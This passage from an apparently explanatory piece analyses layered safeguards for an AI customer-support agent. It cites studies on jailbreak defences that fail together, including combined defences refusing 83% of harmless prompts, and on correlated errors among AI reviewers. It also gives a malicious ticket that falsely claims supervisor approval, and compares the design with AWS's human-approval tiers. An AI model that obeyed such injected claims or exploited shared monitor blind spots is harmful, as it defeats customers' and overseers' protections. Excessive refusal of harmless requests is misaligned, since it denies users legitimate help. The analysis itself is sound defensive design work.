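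*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a study of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its own rules. Every pair of defences that the researchers could measure had a φ between 0.30 and 0.75. If two reviewers each missed 17% of harmful actions and had a φ in that range, between 7% and 13% of harmful actions would get past both. This is only an illustration, because the study tested single messages to a chatbot, not agents.

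Combined safeguards can perform worse than their separate results suggest. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), attacks on six combined jailbreak defences succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with the 47.3% expected from testing each one separately. With a seventh defence added, the system refused 83% of harmless prompts, although only 60% were refused by one or more defences when each ran alone. Much of the overlap in the defences' failures arose because some requests were hard for all of them.

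Using a different model as the second reviewer may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar overlap in errors between language models and a different kind of automated judge, and little gain from using one after the other. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between two models does not show whether both are right or both are wrong.

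The same problem affects an early reviewer and a late one. If the company reviews a file edit before and after the agent makes it, the remaining loss is pLm(1 − q′r), where q′ is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches. With q′ = 0.9 and r = 0.99, the remaining loss is 0.02pL. If the second reviewer catches only half of those misses, the loss is 0.09pL, only slightly less than the 0.11pL from later review alone.

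Layers are less likely to fail together if they rely on different evidence. The malicious ticket's claim of a supervisor's approval might fool the agent, a hurried manager, and an automated reviewer that sees the ticket, but the account rule doesn't depend on that claim.

That rule has its own weakness, because a stolen password defeats the rules on reading, address changes and replies all at once. The thief probably doesn't control the phone number on file, so calling it protects better than adding a fourth rule based on the login.

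### Comparison with AWS's tiers

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), also sorts actions by risk, using three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously. Medium-risk actions run while an operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. A change of postal address would fall into one of the first two tiers, which broadly matches the table.

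A second page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter. It lets read-only operations run without approval but calls for one person's approval even for low-risk writes, and stricter approval for deletions, financial transactions and messages to outsiders. Someone would then have to approve every address change and every reply, which could mean hundreds of prompts a day at a busy support desk. The same page warns that too many reviews lead to rubber-stamping.

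The table is more permissive about writing because the account rule limits each change to one customer. It is stricter about reading, to prevent leaks through the reply.

The stricter page also says that a language model exposed to untrusted text must not make the final decision on how risky an action is. In the table, fixed rules choose the route for changes to customer records, which meets this requirement. The process for replies doesn't fully meet it, because an automated reviewer decides which drafts reach the manager. A company wanting to follow AWS on this point could add a fixed rule that holds any reply containing an amount of money.

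AWS also requires a time limit on approvals, which the table does not include. If the manager is away when the bakery asks for a new contact email, the request should go to a second person. If nobody answers, the old address should stay in place.
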